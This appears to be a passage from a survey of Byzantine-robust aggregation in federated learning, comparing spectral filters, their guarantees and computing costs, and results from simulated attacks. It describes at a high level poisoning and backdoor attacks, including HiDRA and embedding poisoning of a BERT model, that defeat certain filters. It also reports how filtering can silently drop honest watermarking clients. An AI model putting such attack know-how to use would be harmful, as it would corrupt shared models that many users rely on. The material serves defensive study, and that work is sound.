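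The proof for RandEigen itself gives much less. It requires ε to be below 1/12, or about 8 percent, and the honest updates to be stable. Stability is no real restriction here, because Lee and colleagues choose such generous constants that every set of honest updates qualifies. For the version without projection, they bound the expected error by

√20 · (2/ε + 2) · σ,

where σ is the standard deviation of the honest updates along their worst direction. The bound doesn't contain d, but it grows as corrupted clients become rarer. It is 188σ when 5 percent of clients are corrupted and 903σ when 1 percent are, while CAF's bound for 5 corrupted clients out of 100 is 0.59σ. Lee and colleagues extend their result to the projected version only in expectation.

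The stopping rule also looks fragile. If 100 honest clients have normally distributed deviations along the top direction, the average distance is about 0.3 times the largest, so one pass removes about 30 clients. This changes the top eigenvalue by far more than one part in 100,000, so the loop continues. With ε = 0.05, it ends once 75 or fewer clients remain, which is a tolerable loss. With ε = 0.2, which Lee and colleagues use in many experiments, the threshold (1 − 5ε)n is zero, and the algorithm as printed could remove almost every client in its 40 passes. Their trained models stayed accurate, so their code presumably stops earlier.

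### How fast RandEigen is

Lee and colleagues found that RandEigen was about 15 times as fast as a filter with full eigendecomposition at d = 1,000, and over 300 times as fast above d = 8,000. At d = 1,000, the projection only shortens the updates to about 690 coordinates, so most of the speedup probably comes from the power method.

In training runs with 100 clients and an image network of about 260,000 parameters, RandEigen took about 2.5 seconds per step to aggregate the updates, compared with about 37 for the chunked filter. With 20 clients and a BERT model of about 134 million parameters, it took 1.6 to 1.8 seconds, even though the server had about 100 times as many numbers to process. A method whose running time grows with nd (clients times parameters) should have taken minutes, so the reported times may cover only part of the model.

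RandEigen was much faster than the textbook filter in these comparisons, but Lee and colleagues did not compare it with computing exact inner products. Projecting 100 updates with a million coordinates takes ndk ≈ 1.4 × 10¹¹ operations, 14 times as many as computing all their inner products. Projection with a dense random matrix saves work only when the number of clients exceeds k, the number of coordinates that remain.

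The random matrix takes up about 5.5 gigabytes for a million parameters if the server stores it whole. Shestakov, Aletov and Beznosikov (2026), in *On Johnson-Lindenstrauss Transforms for Byzantine-Robust Optimization*, consider dense random matrices impractical for modern models and test alternatives that need less memory and computation. Their fastest version multiplies each layer's weight matrix by one small random matrix on each side. Halving the size of an update for ResNet-18, an image classifier with about 11 million parameters, took 6.5 milliseconds on a graphics processor and 93 megabytes of memory. They estimate that a single dense matrix for the same job would take up 37 terabytes. Their defence compares clients with a gradient that the server trusts, so their results don't show how well a spectral filter would work on such projections.

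The table gives approximate costs for 100 clients, 10 of them corrupted, and a million parameters, allowing 20 passes.

| Method | Operations per round | Largest additional matrix | Effect on the filter's guarantee |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full eigendecomposition | 2 × 10¹⁹ | 4 TB | none |
| Blocks of 1,000 coordinates | 2 × 10¹³ | 4 MB | error bound up to 32 times larger |
| RandEigen | 1.4 × 10¹¹ | 5.5 GB | separate, much looser bound |
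| CAF with the power method | 6 × 10¹⁰ | none | weaker by a constant factor |
| Inner products | 10¹⁰ | 40 KB | none |
| Plain average | 10⁸ | none | no protection |

### The claim of a fundamental bottleneck

Choudhary and colleagues argue that robust aggregation with a dimension-free guarantee inherently requires heavy computation. They construct sets of updates for which anyone who has the robust average can compute the direction of largest variance in little more time than it takes to read the updates. On these sets, such an aggregator can't be much faster than the best method of finding that direction. They put the running time of the best known methods at order d³ and conclude that the bottleneck is hard to avoid in general.

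Filtering slows aggregation substantially only if finding the direction of greatest variance takes a lot of computation. The d³ figure applies to exact methods that use the full covariance matrix. Choudhary and colleagues say in their footnotes that approximate methods take about n²d operations. Their largest experiment had 100 clients (n) and 1.7 million parameters (d), so d³ is about 5 × 10¹⁸ and n²d is 1.7 × 10¹⁰. At the lower figure, a server could have filtered whole updates in their experiments.

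A filter can find a usable direction in fewer than n²d operations. Choudhary and colleagues require an approximation error that shrinks in proportion to 1/n, so the power method needs about n log d repetitions of about nd operations each. A filter works with any direction whose variance is within a constant factor of the largest, and the power method can find one in about log d repetitions. Each pass of a filter could therefore take little longer than reading the updates.

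Later algorithms show that the bottleneck came from a particular way of computing the top eigenvector. CAF with the power method ran on whole updates with hundreds of thousands of coordinates and kept a dimension-free guarantee. Kolluri and Saxena later co-authored RandEigen, whose running time is proportional to nd, up to logarithmic factors. Chunked filters are vulnerable because researchers worked around the bottleneck by filtering each update in chunks.

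### Nearly linear-time estimators

Theorists had developed fast estimators before most of this work on federated learning. *High-Dimensional Robust Mean Estimation in Nearly-Linear Time* (Cheng, Diakonikolas and Ge, 2018) introduced the first estimator whose running time is nearly proportional to nd when ε is fixed. The estimator solves a series of semidefinite programs, a type of optimisation problem over matrices, each built around the current guess for the mean.

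However, the running time can grow steeply as ε shrinks. *Quantum Entropy Scoring for Fast Robust Mean Estimation and Improved Outlier Detection* (Dong, Hopkins and Li, 2019) gives the best earlier running time as the smaller of nd/ε⁶ and nd², up to logarithmic factors. With 100 clients, a million parameters and ε = 0.1, both are 10¹⁴, ten thousand times the figure for the inner products.

Dong and colleagues removed the factor of 1/ε⁶. Their filter scores each point along many high-variance directions at once, so it needs far fewer passes, and its total time is nearly proportional to nd regardless of ε. It combined this running time with a near-optimal error bound six years before Lee and colleagues described RandEigen as the first aggregator to do so.

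Apparently nobody has yet trained a neural network with one of these estimators. Zhu and colleagues point out that the estimators would bring the computation needed for robust federated learning close to that of the coordinate-wise median, but they used blocks in their experiments and left open the question of a simple, practical protocol with linear running time. Choudhary and colleagues set the 2018 method aside because they knew of no solver that could handle its semidefinite programs for large d. Dong and colleagues tested their scores on outlier detection in fixed datasets.

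With a hundred clients, a server would gain little from nearly-linear-time filters. Their main advantage is that they need fewer passes, and extra passes take almost no time once the server has computed the inner products between updates. These filters could help with tens of thousands of clients per round, when computing the inner products becomes slow because it takes about n²d operations for n clients and d parameters. For 10,000 clients and a million parameters, n²d is 10¹⁴ and nd is 10¹⁰, though the faster filters' logarithmic factors and constants would offset part of the difference.

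Theoretical work on memory is even less applicable to federated training. In *Streaming Algorithms for High-Dimensional Robust Statistics*, Diakonikolas and colleagues reduce memory use from order d² to nearly order d by reading each vector once and discarding it. But their algorithm needs about d²/ε vectors, or ten trillion clients for a million parameters and ε = 0.1.

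## Controlled experiments with attacked training runs

A server with a hundred clients has enough compute to filter whole updates, but the theorems guarantee little for a deep network at that scale. Researchers therefore train networks under simulated attack and measure the damage. Spectral filters have done well in most of these tests. The main exception is that an attack designed against filters that work on blocks of coordinates reduced image classifiers to chance accuracy.

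### The usual design

Researchers split a public dataset among roughly 10 to 100 simulated clients and give an attacker control of a fixed share of them, usually between a tenth and a third. The corrupted clients carry out the same attack throughout training. After about 20 to 2,000 rounds, the researchers measure the model's accuracy on new data and compare it with a run that had no attack.

Most tests use MNIST, a set of handwritten digits, and Fashion-MNIST, a set of small pictures of clothes. Both have ten classes, so random guessing is right about 10 percent of the time. To give clients different data, researchers draw each client's mix of classes from a Dirichlet distribution, whose parameter α controls how uneven the mixes are. At α = 10 they are fairly even, and at α = 0.1 most clients have examples from only a few classes.

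The same attacks appear in paper after paper.

| Attack | Aim |
|---|---|
| Label flipping | Teach the model wrong labels |
| Sign flipping | Drive training in the wrong direction |
| Fall of Empires | Turn the combined update against the honest average |
| A Little Is Enough | Do damage while staying within the normal spread of honest updates |
| Mimic | Make the model favour some honest clients' data over others' |
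| Krum attack, trimmed-mean attack | Lower accuracy when the server uses that particular rule |
| HiDRA | Lower accuracy when the server uses a spectral filter |
| Model poisoning | Make the model misclassify chosen inputs |
| Model replacement, distributed backdoor, embedding poisoning | Plant a backdoor |

This design makes defences easy to compare, but it favours them because researchers normally tell the server how many clients are corrupted, which a real operator wouldn't know. The experiments are also small. The image networks have a few hundred thousand parameters, and many tests have only ten or so honest clients. With so few honest clients, a filter can improve only slightly on the trimmed mean, even in theory.

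### Attacks meant for other rules

Zhu and colleagues tested their filters on MNIST and Fashion-MNIST with 100 clients, 20 of them corrupted. They assigned the data to clients at random, so honest clients held similar data. The filters worked on blocks of 1,000 coordinates and used a hand-set variance limit. The limit was 10⁻⁵ in most runs and 10⁻⁴ for the distributed backdoor attack, which started from a previously trained model.

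The experiments compared the filters with nine other rules under six attacks. The threshold filter and the no-regret version stayed accurate under all six, while every other rule failed at least once. Krum lost accuracy under the attack designed for it. The trimmed mean failed against the attack designed for it and against model poisoning, and the median failed against model poisoning. All three variants of Bulyan, which adds a selection step to a simpler rule, also failed. Krum and two methods by Karimireddy and colleagues were less accurate than the others even without an attack, and the gap was wider with 1,000 clients.

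The bucketed filters did worse than the plain ones, and Zhu and colleagues suspect this is because bucketing lowers the breakdown point. When 20 of 100 clients are corrupted and clients are grouped at random, about 36 percent of buckets of two contain a corrupted client. For buckets of three, the share is about 49 percent, which is close to the most that any rule can tolerate.

The comparison was uneven, however, because Krum and the trimmed mean each faced an attack designed to defeat them, while none of the six attacks targeted spectral filters. Good results against attacks designed for other rules are weak evidence of how well a filter would withstand attackers who adapt to it.

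### Clients with different classes

Random splits also avoid the harder problem of honest clients whose updates differ widely. In *Fixing by Mixing*, Allouah and colleagues tested nearest-neighbour mixing, which averages each update with those closest to it before the server applies a robust rule. They trained a small convolutional network on MNIST with 17 clients, 4 of them corrupted, and very uneven data (α = 0.1). Without an attack, the model reached 98 percent accuracy. The table gives each method's lowest accuracy, in percent, across five attacks.

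| Rule | Alone | With bucketing | With mixing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Krum | 10 | 36 | 70 |
| Geometric median | 58 | 40 | 75 |
| Coordinate-wise median | 19 | 43 | 75 |
| Trimmed mean | 27 | 43 | 79 |

Every rule had its highest worst-case accuracy with mixing, and the worst case is what matters when the attacker chooses the attack. Mixing did worse in some individual comparisons. Against the A Little Is Enough attack, for example, the geometric median reached 92 percent alone and 81 percent with mixing. The results also varied a lot between runs. The bucketed median's 43 percent has a standard deviation of 21 points over five runs. All these figures are the highest accuracy reached at any point in training, so they somewhat overstate how well every method performed.

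With 4 corrupted clients out of 17, the lowest accuracy rose from 27 to 79 percent, even though mixing raises the trimmed mean's κ from 3.9 to 11.9. The worst-case theory does not predict this improvement.

Bucketing probably struggled because four of the 17 clients, or 23.5 percent, were malicious, which is close to the most it can tolerate. *Enhanced Byzantine-Robust Federated Learning Via Truncated-Quadratic Loss for Heterogeneous Data* points out that averaging updates in pairs can lower a rule's breakdown point to one quarter.

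On the harder CIFAR-10 photos, two corrupted clients out of 17 were enough to defeat some defences. When the server used bucketing and the data was moderately uneven (α = 1), A Little Is Enough held accuracy close to 10 percent for both the geometric median and the coordinate-wise median. With more even data (α = 10), the bucketed geometric median reached only about 30 percent, and the bucketed coordinate-wise median stayed at 10 percent. Mixing did much better in both settings. Label flipping was a far weaker attack, and every method reached reasonable accuracy against it.

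None of the four rules in that study is a spectral filter. Allouah and colleagues tested a spectral filter called CAF, which needs no variance limit, on a network of 431,080 parameters with ten honest clients. They added one corrupted client when the honest data was sorted by label, three when α was 0.1 and five when α was 1. Because the number of attackers rose as the data became more even, the tests can't separate the two effects, and none combined many attackers with extreme imbalance.

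Under label flipping, CAF reached about 90 percent, almost the same as training without an attack. The trimmed mean and the two medians reached just over 50 percent at best. CAF also did best under sign flipping, at close to 80 percent. Multi-Krum, which averages several of the updates with the best Krum scores, matched CAF under label flipping on Fashion-MNIST but fell well behind on MNIST and under sign flipping.

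These results are much better than the theorem guarantees. With 5 corrupted clients out of 15, CAF's κ is 12, which allows an error of 3.5 times the honest updates' standard deviation in the direction where they vary most. CAF was as accurate on MNIST as the rule that checks every possible set of honest clients, so the faster method seems to lose little accuracy. In a timing test with 30 clients and ten million parameters, CAF took 100 times as long as a plain average, the geometric median 126 times as long, and the exhaustive rule about 117,000 times as long.

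CAF's lead over the older rules might well be smaller without the privacy noise that was included in every run. This noise is equally strong in every direction. With ten honest clients, such noise has a trace about nine times its top eigenvalue, which is the most favourable ratio possible for a spectral filter.

The other reason is that the older rules ran without mixing. In *Fixing by Mixing*, from the same research group, mixing raised the trimmed mean's accuracy from 37 to 95 percent under label flipping. That experiment used a different network setup and no privacy noise, so the numbers are not directly comparable. Still, the comparison omits a trimmed mean with mixing, which would have been the most informative baseline for CAF.

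Allouah and colleagues also ran CAF with 100 clients holding similar data, five of which used the A Little Is Enough attack. CAF reached 83 percent accuracy on MNIST and 72 percent on Fashion-MNIST, matching unattacked training with comparable privacy protection. These figures are low because the experiment protected each client's whole dataset, which takes much more noise than protecting single examples. When the corrupted clients also helped a curious server undo part of the noise, the honest clients had to add more, and accuracy on MNIST fell by 8 points.

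Newer work does not settle how filters compare with simpler rules. In 2026 tests on MNIST, Fashion-MNIST and CIFAR-10, the truncated-quadratic paper reports that its own rule gave the best results in most cases. It also reports that clipping rules broke down against large corrupted updates when clients' data differed strongly. But its table of compared rules contains no spectral filter.

### An attack aimed at filters

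Choudhary and colleagues designed the HiDRA attack against the filters that Zhu and colleagues had tested. It exploits the fact that these filters lose accuracy by processing updates in blocks and stop filtering at a fixed variance threshold. Lee and colleagues later used HiDRA to compare those filters with RandEigen, which filters whole updates and has no preset variance threshold.

The image tests used 100 clients and 100 training steps, with results averaged over five runs. The text test used 20 clients and 20 steps to fine-tune BERT to classify sentences from the SST-2 dataset as positive or negative. One client in five was corrupted. The table shows accuracy in percent.

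| Test | Plain average | Threshold filter in blocks | No-regret filter in blocks | RandEigen |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST, no attack | 94.5 | 93.0 | 93.5 | 94.5 |
| MNIST, trimmed-mean attack | 14.7 | 94.1 | 93.8 | 94.1 |
| MNIST, HiDRA | 10.0 | 9.8 | 10.0 | 93.4 |
| Fashion-MNIST, no attack | 81.1 | 81.1 | 81.0 | 81.1 |
| Fashion-MNIST, trimmed-mean attack | 12.3 | 78.0 | 78.4 | 77.8 |
| Fashion-MNIST, HiDRA | 8.8 | 10.1 | 10.5 | 76.8 |
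| SST-2, no attack | 94.5 | 92.9 | 93.7 | 92.5 |
| SST-2, HiDRA | 44.8 | 43.7 | 47.1 | 92.7 |

Both block filters stopped the trimmed-mean attack, which destroys a model trained with the plain average, but they gave no protection against HiDRA. Under HiDRA, the image models were no more accurate than random guessing among ten classes, and the text models were slightly less accurate than a coin toss. This result is especially informative because it refutes a claim of protection that had held up against six other attacks.

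RandEigen kept the models working under attack. Lee and colleagues say that it fully mitigates HiDRA, but this slightly overstates the result on Fashion-MNIST, where accuracy was about four points lower than without an attack. When there was no attack, RandEigen lowered accuracy by at most two points, with the largest loss on SST-2. Differences of a point or two mean little in these experiments. In one backdoor test on MNIST, for example, the threshold filter scored 95.0 percent, two points higher than with no attack.

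Lee and colleagues attribute RandEigen's success to using whole updates and removing the preset threshold. The comparison makes both changes at once, so we can't tell how much each contributes. Testing a fixed-threshold filter on whole updates would have helped separate their effects.

HiDRA was adapted to the older filters, not to RandEigen. Lee and colleagues acknowledge that the version they ran is overfitted to the sharp thresholds of the earlier defences, and they give this as a reason why RandEigen removes it. Two of them had helped design HiDRA, so they were well placed to build an attack on the new stopping rule, but the attacks they list do not include one. RandEigen is therefore in much the same position as the block filters were before HiDRA, having withstood attacks meant for other defences.

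Lee and colleagues found that RandEigen gave similar results with up to 33 percent of clients corrupted. Beyond that, either accuracy dropped sharply or backdoors succeeded as often as with no defence.

### Backdoors and targeted attacks

Lee and colleagues also measured the attack success rate for backdoors and targeted attacks. The table gives this rate in percent, again with a fifth of the clients corrupted.

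| Attack | Plain average | Threshold filter in blocks | No-regret filter in blocks | RandEigen |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Two backdoors, image data | 20–35 | 3–14 | 3–13 | 3–14 |
| Model poisoning, image data | 100 | 30 | 10 | 10 |
| Embedding poisoning, SST-2 | 100 | 9.1 | 6.6 | 6.6 |

With the plain average, the embedding attack succeeded every time while the model's ordinary accuracy stayed at 94 percent. All three filters cut the success rate sharply. Some of the remaining successes are probably ordinary errors, since the Fashion-MNIST models misclassify at least a fifth of all images. The model-poisoning figures are all multiples of 10 percent, so there were probably few target images, and the difference between 30 and 10 percent may reflect very few cases.

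RandEigen was no better than the block filters against the image backdoors. Its advantage was mainly against HiDRA, an attack tailored to RandEigen's predecessors.

Lee and colleagues also tried three attacks from outside federated learning. Two poison part of the training data when a single organisation trains a model on data it has gathered itself. RandEigen cut their success rates from 87 and 93 percent to about 4 and 3 percent, and reduced accuracy by less than one percentage point. The third normally inserts a backdoor by editing a finished model. Adapted to federated training, it succeeded about 94 percent of the time against plain averaging and at most 2.5 percent against RandEigen. This brings the total to nine different attacks, though Lee and colleagues count ten, apparently because they ran HiDRA on both images and text.

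All nine attacks are suitable targets for a filter because they produce gradients that lie far from the clean ones. Lee and colleagues saw this when they plotted gradients from a selection of the attacks, and they chose their defence because many earlier papers had noticed the same pattern. Results on many such attacks are weaker evidence than they look, since each attack tests much the same ability.

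The guarantee does not cover attacks that barely shift the average in any one step, which Lee and colleagues leave to future work. They mention an existing backdoor whose poisoned examples produce internal representations that are statistically hard to distinguish from those of clean examples. They write that defences that limit the shift would not stop an attacker who achieved the same for gradients.

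### Tested versions and proved versions

In most of these experiments, the researchers tested something that the theorems don't cover.

| Defence | What the proof assumes | What the tests used |
|---|---|---|
| Block filters | Whole updates, and one local step per round for deep networks | Blocks of 1,000 coordinates, and five passes over each client's data per round |
| RandEigen | Fewer than 1 in 12 clients corrupted | 1 in 5 corrupted in the main tests |
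| CAF | Gradients short enough that clipping never takes effect | Clipped gradients |
| Mixing | A constant learning rate and a model picked at random from the run | A decaying learning rate and the best accuracy of the run |

The mismatch is largest for the block filters. With 60,000 training images split among 100 clients and batches of 10, five passes over the data take each client 300 local steps before it reports, whereas the theorem for deep networks allows only one. So neither the filters' earlier successes nor their defeat by HiDRA tested any theorem about whole updates.

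The gaps in clipping and model selection matter less, because clipping is a deliberate part of private training and picking the best model of a run is common practice. The corrupted share is a more serious gap, because RandEigen's error bound does not apply at 20 percent corruption.

The number of corrupted clients is known in the tests but not in practice. *Simple Minimax Optimal Byzantine Robust Algorithm for Nonconvex Objectives* (Murata, Niwa and colleagues, 2024) proposes a rule whose settings don't depend on that number. Clients report momentum, and the server keeps a client's report only if at least half of all the reports lie within a set radius of it, then averages the reports it has kept.

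The server must instead know roughly how far apart honest reports can be, since Jain and colleagues ruled out methods that know neither quantity. With this rule, the lasting error is of order ε²G_max² instead of the usual εG², where G_max again bounds how far any single honest gradient is from the average. Ignoring constants, the new rule is therefore better when ε is below (G/G_max)². Murata and colleagues measured G_max at roughly one to three times G for several networks on MNIST, CIFAR-10 and a more realistic federated dataset. At a ratio of three, the new rule loses its advantage once more than a ninth of the clients are corrupted.

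A fixed radius also has the usual weakness of distance checks in high dimensions. A filter avoids this weakness by detecting clients that agree with each other, but the next experiment shows that this can harm honest clients.

### Honest clients that look like attackers

Huang, Shao and Baluta (2025), in *Watermark Robustness and Radioactivity May Be at Odds in Federated Learning*, used RandEigen in training runs without any hostile clients. They studied watermarks, statistical patterns that a language model leaves in the text it generates and that anyone with a secret key can detect. A second model trained on watermarked text can retain a trace of the pattern in its predictions, and a client could use this trace to prove that its data contributed to the model. The experiments tested whether a server that wanted to hide this contribution could remove the trace by filtering.

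Thirty clients fine-tuned models from the Pythia family, with up to 410 million parameters, on ordinary web text (C4) and on a set of instructions and answers (Alpaca). Two, five or nine of the clients trained on watermarked text, and all 30 followed the rules.

With plain averaging and two watermarking clients, the watermark was easy to detect in the larger model. On Alpaca, the chance of seeing a pattern this strong in a model that had not trained on the watermarked text was about 5 × 10⁻²⁴. With RandEigen, this p-value rose to 0.28, which is not evidence of a watermark. The filter removed the watermarking clients' updates nearly every time. On C4, with a 160-million-parameter model, only 3.5 percent of those updates passed the filter.

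| Watermarking clients (of 30) | Their updates that survived | Share of removed clients that had no watermark |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 3.5% | 48% |
| 5 | 8.4% | 54% |
| 9 | 9.9% | 50% |

The last column shows that about half of the clients removed were ordinary. If the percentages are averages over rounds, the filter discarded around 2 of the 28 ordinary clients per round in the first case and around 8 of the 21 in the last. With nine watermarking clients, the server averaged only about 14 of the 30 updates.

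One of the watermarking schemes is designed to produce text that looks like the model's normal output to anyone without the key. Its trace was undetectable in the fine-tuned model even with plain averaging. RandEigen still removed 99.8 percent of the updates from clients using this scheme when the other clients trained on natural text, because the watermarked text was machine-written and so its updates stood out. When every client trained on machine-written text, 61 percent of the updates from the watermarking clients got through.

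In that last case there was no meaningful minority to remove, but RandEigen kept removing clients. About 93 percent of those it removed had no watermark, which is what random selection would produce if 2 of the 30 clients had one. On the same assumption, it removed about 11 clients per round unnecessarily. This fits the concern in the previous section that RandEigen's stopping rule removes too many clients when their updates are all alike.

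None of this showed up in the usual measure of quality, the model's loss on held-out text. Filtering increased that loss by at most 0.34 percent, and in one case reduced it by 2.9 percent. Few clients lost their influence, so the evaluation mostly measured how well the model served everyone else. An operator could therefore filter out a group of honest users and see no sign of it in the overall figures.

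The study is encouraging for defence against attacks in one way, because its filter ran on the fine-tuning of language models with hundreds of millions of parameters and reliably found a small group with a consistent signal. But the ordinary clients all held similar data, which makes any group with a different source of text easy to find. Huang and colleagues list this as a limitation, along with their use of a single model family and a single filter. On real phones, many groups differ in many ways, so any one of them might be harder to isolate, or a filter might remove several. The server in these tests was also given the true size of the minority, but that number would not help determine whether the minority was hostile.

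## Evidence from deployed and open-participation training

In the previous section's simulations, the attacker usually controlled between a tenth and a third of the clients. In a real system, that share depends on who can join and how hard it is to take over a client. Operators also often hide individual updates from the server to protect privacy, so the server can't filter them.

### Corrupted shares among millions of phones

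Shejwalkar, Houmansadr and colleagues (2021), in *Back to the Drawing Board*, argue that attackers control a far smaller share of clients in phone networks than researchers assume. Google's keyboard had about a billion installations, so controlling a quarter of its clients would take 250 million phones. They put the realistic limit at 0.1 percent of clients for attackers who can only feed bad data to the app, and at 0.01 percent for attackers who break into phones and send any update they like. These estimates come from surveys and discussions among experts, not counts of hijacked phones, and two of the four authors worked at Google.

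Their argument is mainly about cost. Phones to break into cost about $25 each to buy, so 0.01 percent of a billion phones would cost $2.5 million. The attacker must also evade malware detection and pay engineers to keep up with changes to the app. Someone with that much access could make more money by stealing bank logins. An insider at the app's maker could reach a much larger share of phones, but would probably control the server too, and no aggregation rule protects against an attacker who controls the server.

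With these shares, Shejwalkar and colleagues attacked training runs that used the plain average. The table shows accuracy in percent.

| Dataset | No attack | 0.1% of clients have bad data | 0.01% of clients send crafted updates |
|---|---|---|---|
| FEMNIST (handwritten characters) | 83.4 | 81.4 | 73.4 |
| CIFAR-10 (photos) | 86.6 | 85.1 | 82.9 |
| Purchase (shopping records) | 85.4 | 85.3 | 76.4 |

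The paper calls the plain average highly robust on this evidence, which is too generous. With one malicious client in ten thousand, the model's accuracy fell by 10 points on FEMNIST and 9 on Purchase. Elsewhere, the paper describes a smaller fall, from 85 percent to between 78 and 82, as significant for a production system.

The case for simple defences is stronger. With 1 percent of clients corrupted, attacks on robust aggregation rules reduced accuracy by less than one percentage point in most settings. Norm bounding, which clips every update to a maximum length τ, protected the model as well as more elaborate rules did.

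The protection from norm bounding depends heavily on the share of corrupted clients. If a fraction ε of the reports comes from corrupted clients, norm bounding with limit τ keeps them from shifting the average by more than ετ per round. In the earlier language-model example, a client's update was about ten times as long as the true gradient, so if τ is set to the length of that update, the gradient is about 0.1τ long. Corrupted clients can then shift the average by only a thousandth of the gradient's length at ε = 0.0001, but they can cancel the gradient completely at ε = 0.1.

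The study covers spectral filters only briefly. It lists one, divide-and-conquer, which uses a random subset of the coordinates to find the direction in which the updates vary most. Without an attack, this filter reached 86.1 percent accuracy on CIFAR-10, half a percentage point below the plain average. Shejwalkar and colleagues did not test it under attack.

### Replies to the small-share argument

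*BadSampler* (2024) accepts the production settings and presents an attack designed to work within them. Chen, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *Unveiling the Security Risks of Federated Learning in the Wild*, also want more realistic tests, but they treat 1 to 10 percent as a practical share of corrupted clients. That is at least a hundred times the 2021 limit for crafted updates, so researchers who agree that the usual tests exaggerate the danger still disagree about what share of clients an attacker could realistically corrupt.

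In tests with the plain average, attacks became less stable and depended more on the dataset once clients differed in data, hardware and connections. Several attacks that had looked strong stopped working or visibly lowered the model's ordinary accuracy.

One of their arguments, though, underestimates the risk from colluding clients. They put the chance of an attack lasting five rounds at 0.001 percent when the server picks a tenth of the clients each round, but that is the chance that one particular client is picked five times in a row. If 10 of 100 clients collude, the server picks at least one of them in about 67 percent of rounds, and the chance that it does so in five consecutive rounds is about 13 percent.

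Shejwalkar and colleagues also considered only untargeted attacks. A targeted attack may need only a small share of clients because, as in the rare-word example, the attacker needs only about as many clients as there are honest clients to whom the targeted parameter matters. An attacker who controlled a hundred thousand phones out of a billion would have only 0.01 percent of them, but could still outnumber the people who type a particular name.

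The argument also assumes that the operator can keep out fake accounts. Shejwalkar and colleagues say a provider facing millions of them should fix its checks on devices before it uses federated learning.

### What the platforms offer

Chen, Zhao and colleagues compared 14 federated learning platforms, nine from industry and five from universities. They list defences against corrupted updates for only three: Krum for IBM's platform, and Krum and Bulyan for Alibaba's FederatedScope and for Flower. They list no spectral filters. In 2021, Shejwalkar and colleagues wrote that the plain average was the only aggregation rule federated applications used in practice.

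These surveys provide no evidence from deployment to support spectral filters, but they don't show that the filters fail in production either. Operators may consider the threat too small to justify a filter, or may keep their defences secret. A list of built-in features also misses code that a company adds itself. The surveys don't show how often a deployed filter removes honest users, or how well it withstands an attacker who has months to study it.

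### When a few hospitals train together

Hospitals and banks often form much smaller groups. Shejwalkar and colleagues consider crafted updates an unlikely threat in these groups, because members are bound by contract and use professionally maintained software. *Differentially private federated learning with Byzantine-robust aggregation* (2026), which proposes a system for banks and hospitals, instead assumes that a meaningful fraction of the members may be compromised.

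Contracts don't prevent accidental faults, and Malkani (2026) notes in *Who Pays for Byzantine Robustness?* that bad updates can come from miscalibrated scanners and mislabelled data as well as from hacked machines. If four hospitals take part, one faulty hospital is 25 percent of the clients.

Four hospitals are too few for Krum, and Bulyan needs seven clients to tolerate one corrupted client. With four clients, the trimmed mean drops the largest and smallest values and averages the other two, which is the same as taking the median.

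Malkani didn't test a spectral filter, but CAF's formula gives an idea of how large a filter's error could be. With one corrupted hospital out of four, κ is 4.5, so the error can be 2.1 times the honest standard deviation along the worst direction. With one out of six, it can be 1.4 times. A filter's main advantage almost disappears in such a small group because three honest updates vary in at most two directions, so CAF's bound on the squared error is at best half that of the trimmed mean.

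Median-based aggregation can also fail when hospitals hold unequal amounts of data. In one of Malkani's datasets, of skin-lesion images from six centres, the largest centre holds 53.4 percent of the training data. If the server weights clients by their data, the weighted median and the geometric median both always equal that centre's update, because it has more than half the total weight. A corrupted centre of this size would control the model.

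Counting every hospital equally removes this control but can discard useful information. Malkani compared each attacked run with a run in which the attacking hospital was absent, to separate the loss caused by missing honest data from the loss caused by the attack itself. Even a perfect filter could have prevented only the loss from the attack. When the largest skin-lesion centre attacked, rules that count every hospital equally lost 7.5 to 10.4 points of accuracy from the missing data and 2.3 to 3.8 points from the attack. On heart-disease data from four hospitals, they lost 15 to 19 points from the missing data and less than 3 from the attack.

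Rules that depended on the weights fared much worse. The attack itself cost them 16 to 25 points on the skin-lesion data.

Without an attack, the median, the trimmed mean, the geometric median and centered clipping all gave less influence to the hospital with the most unusual updates. This was the smallest hospital in the heart data, with 6 percent of the patients, but tended to be one of the larger hospitals in the skin-lesion data and a set of breast-cancer records. These experiments used only simple models, such as logistic regression, so they don't show how large the effect would be in a deep network.

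### Why secure aggregation blocks a filter

A server that sees individual updates can sometimes reconstruct the training data behind them. Secure aggregation prevents this by letting the server learn only the sum of the updates. Each pair of clients agrees on a random number, which one adds to its update and the other subtracts.

Suppose three clients want to report 3, 5 and 4. The first and second share the number 40, the first and third share −15, and the second and third share 22. They send

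- 3 + 40 − 15 = 28;
- 5 − 40 + 22 = −13;
- 4 + 15 − 22 = −3.

The three reports add up to 12, as the original values do. In practice, the clients do this for every coordinate and use arithmetic that wraps around at a large number, so each report on its own looks random.

A spectral filter relies on how the updates vary around their mean, which the server can't learn from the masked reports. Norm bounding, the simple defence that did so well for phones, has the same problem. The server can ask clients to shorten long updates, but it can't see whether a corrupted client has done so. Allouah and colleagues mention earlier work that adds cryptographic checks on the size of each message. With such checks the server can enforce norm bounding, but it still can't see which clients are sending updates that point in the same direction.

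IBM's platform and Flower each offer both secure aggregation and Krum, according to a table by Chen, Zhao and colleagues. An operator who wants to use Krum with secure aggregation has to modify one of them, because ordinary Krum compares individual updates, which secure aggregation hides.

### Filtering the averages of groups

Velicheti, Xia and Koyejo (2021), in *Secure Byzantine-Robust Distributed Learning via Clustering*, divide clients into random groups. Secure aggregation reveals only each group's average to the server, which applies a robust rule to these averages. Zhu and colleagues propose combining secure aggregation with their bucketed filters in the same way. Clients must first clip their updates and round them to whole-number steps so that secure aggregation's masks work, but this changes only the constants in the guarantee.

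The arrangement reduces communication because a client in a group of five needs to agree on masks with only four others. Like any bucketing, it also tolerates less corruption, and Velicheti and colleagues divide the number of corrupted clients a rule can tolerate by the group size.

When updates from 100 clients, 10 of them corrupted, are averaged in groups of five, about 8 of the 20 groups contain a corrupted client. This raises CAF's κ from 0.84 to 36. Averaging five honest updates cuts their variance to a fifth, which partly offsets the increase, but the bound on the squared error still grows more than eightfold. In about one round in ten, the corrupted clients all land in different groups, so half of the averages are corrupt and no rule can guarantee a sensible estimate.

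The largest workable group size depends heavily on the fraction ε of clients that are corrupted. A group of s clients contains no corrupted client with probability roughly (1 − ε)^s, which must stay above one half.

| Corrupted share of clients | Largest group size |
|---|---|
| 10% | 6 |
| 1% | 68 |
| 0.1% | 692 |
| 0.01% | 6,931 |

If the 2021 estimates for phones are right, the server could hide each update in the average of a group of thousands and still filter the group averages, provided that each round has enough clients to fill many groups. A collaboration among hospitals has too few clients for this.

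Velicheti and colleagues tested the method on CIFAR-10 with 60 clients, 12 of which trained on wrong labels. With groups of three, Krum and a trimmed mean both worked, but accuracy fell as the groups grew.

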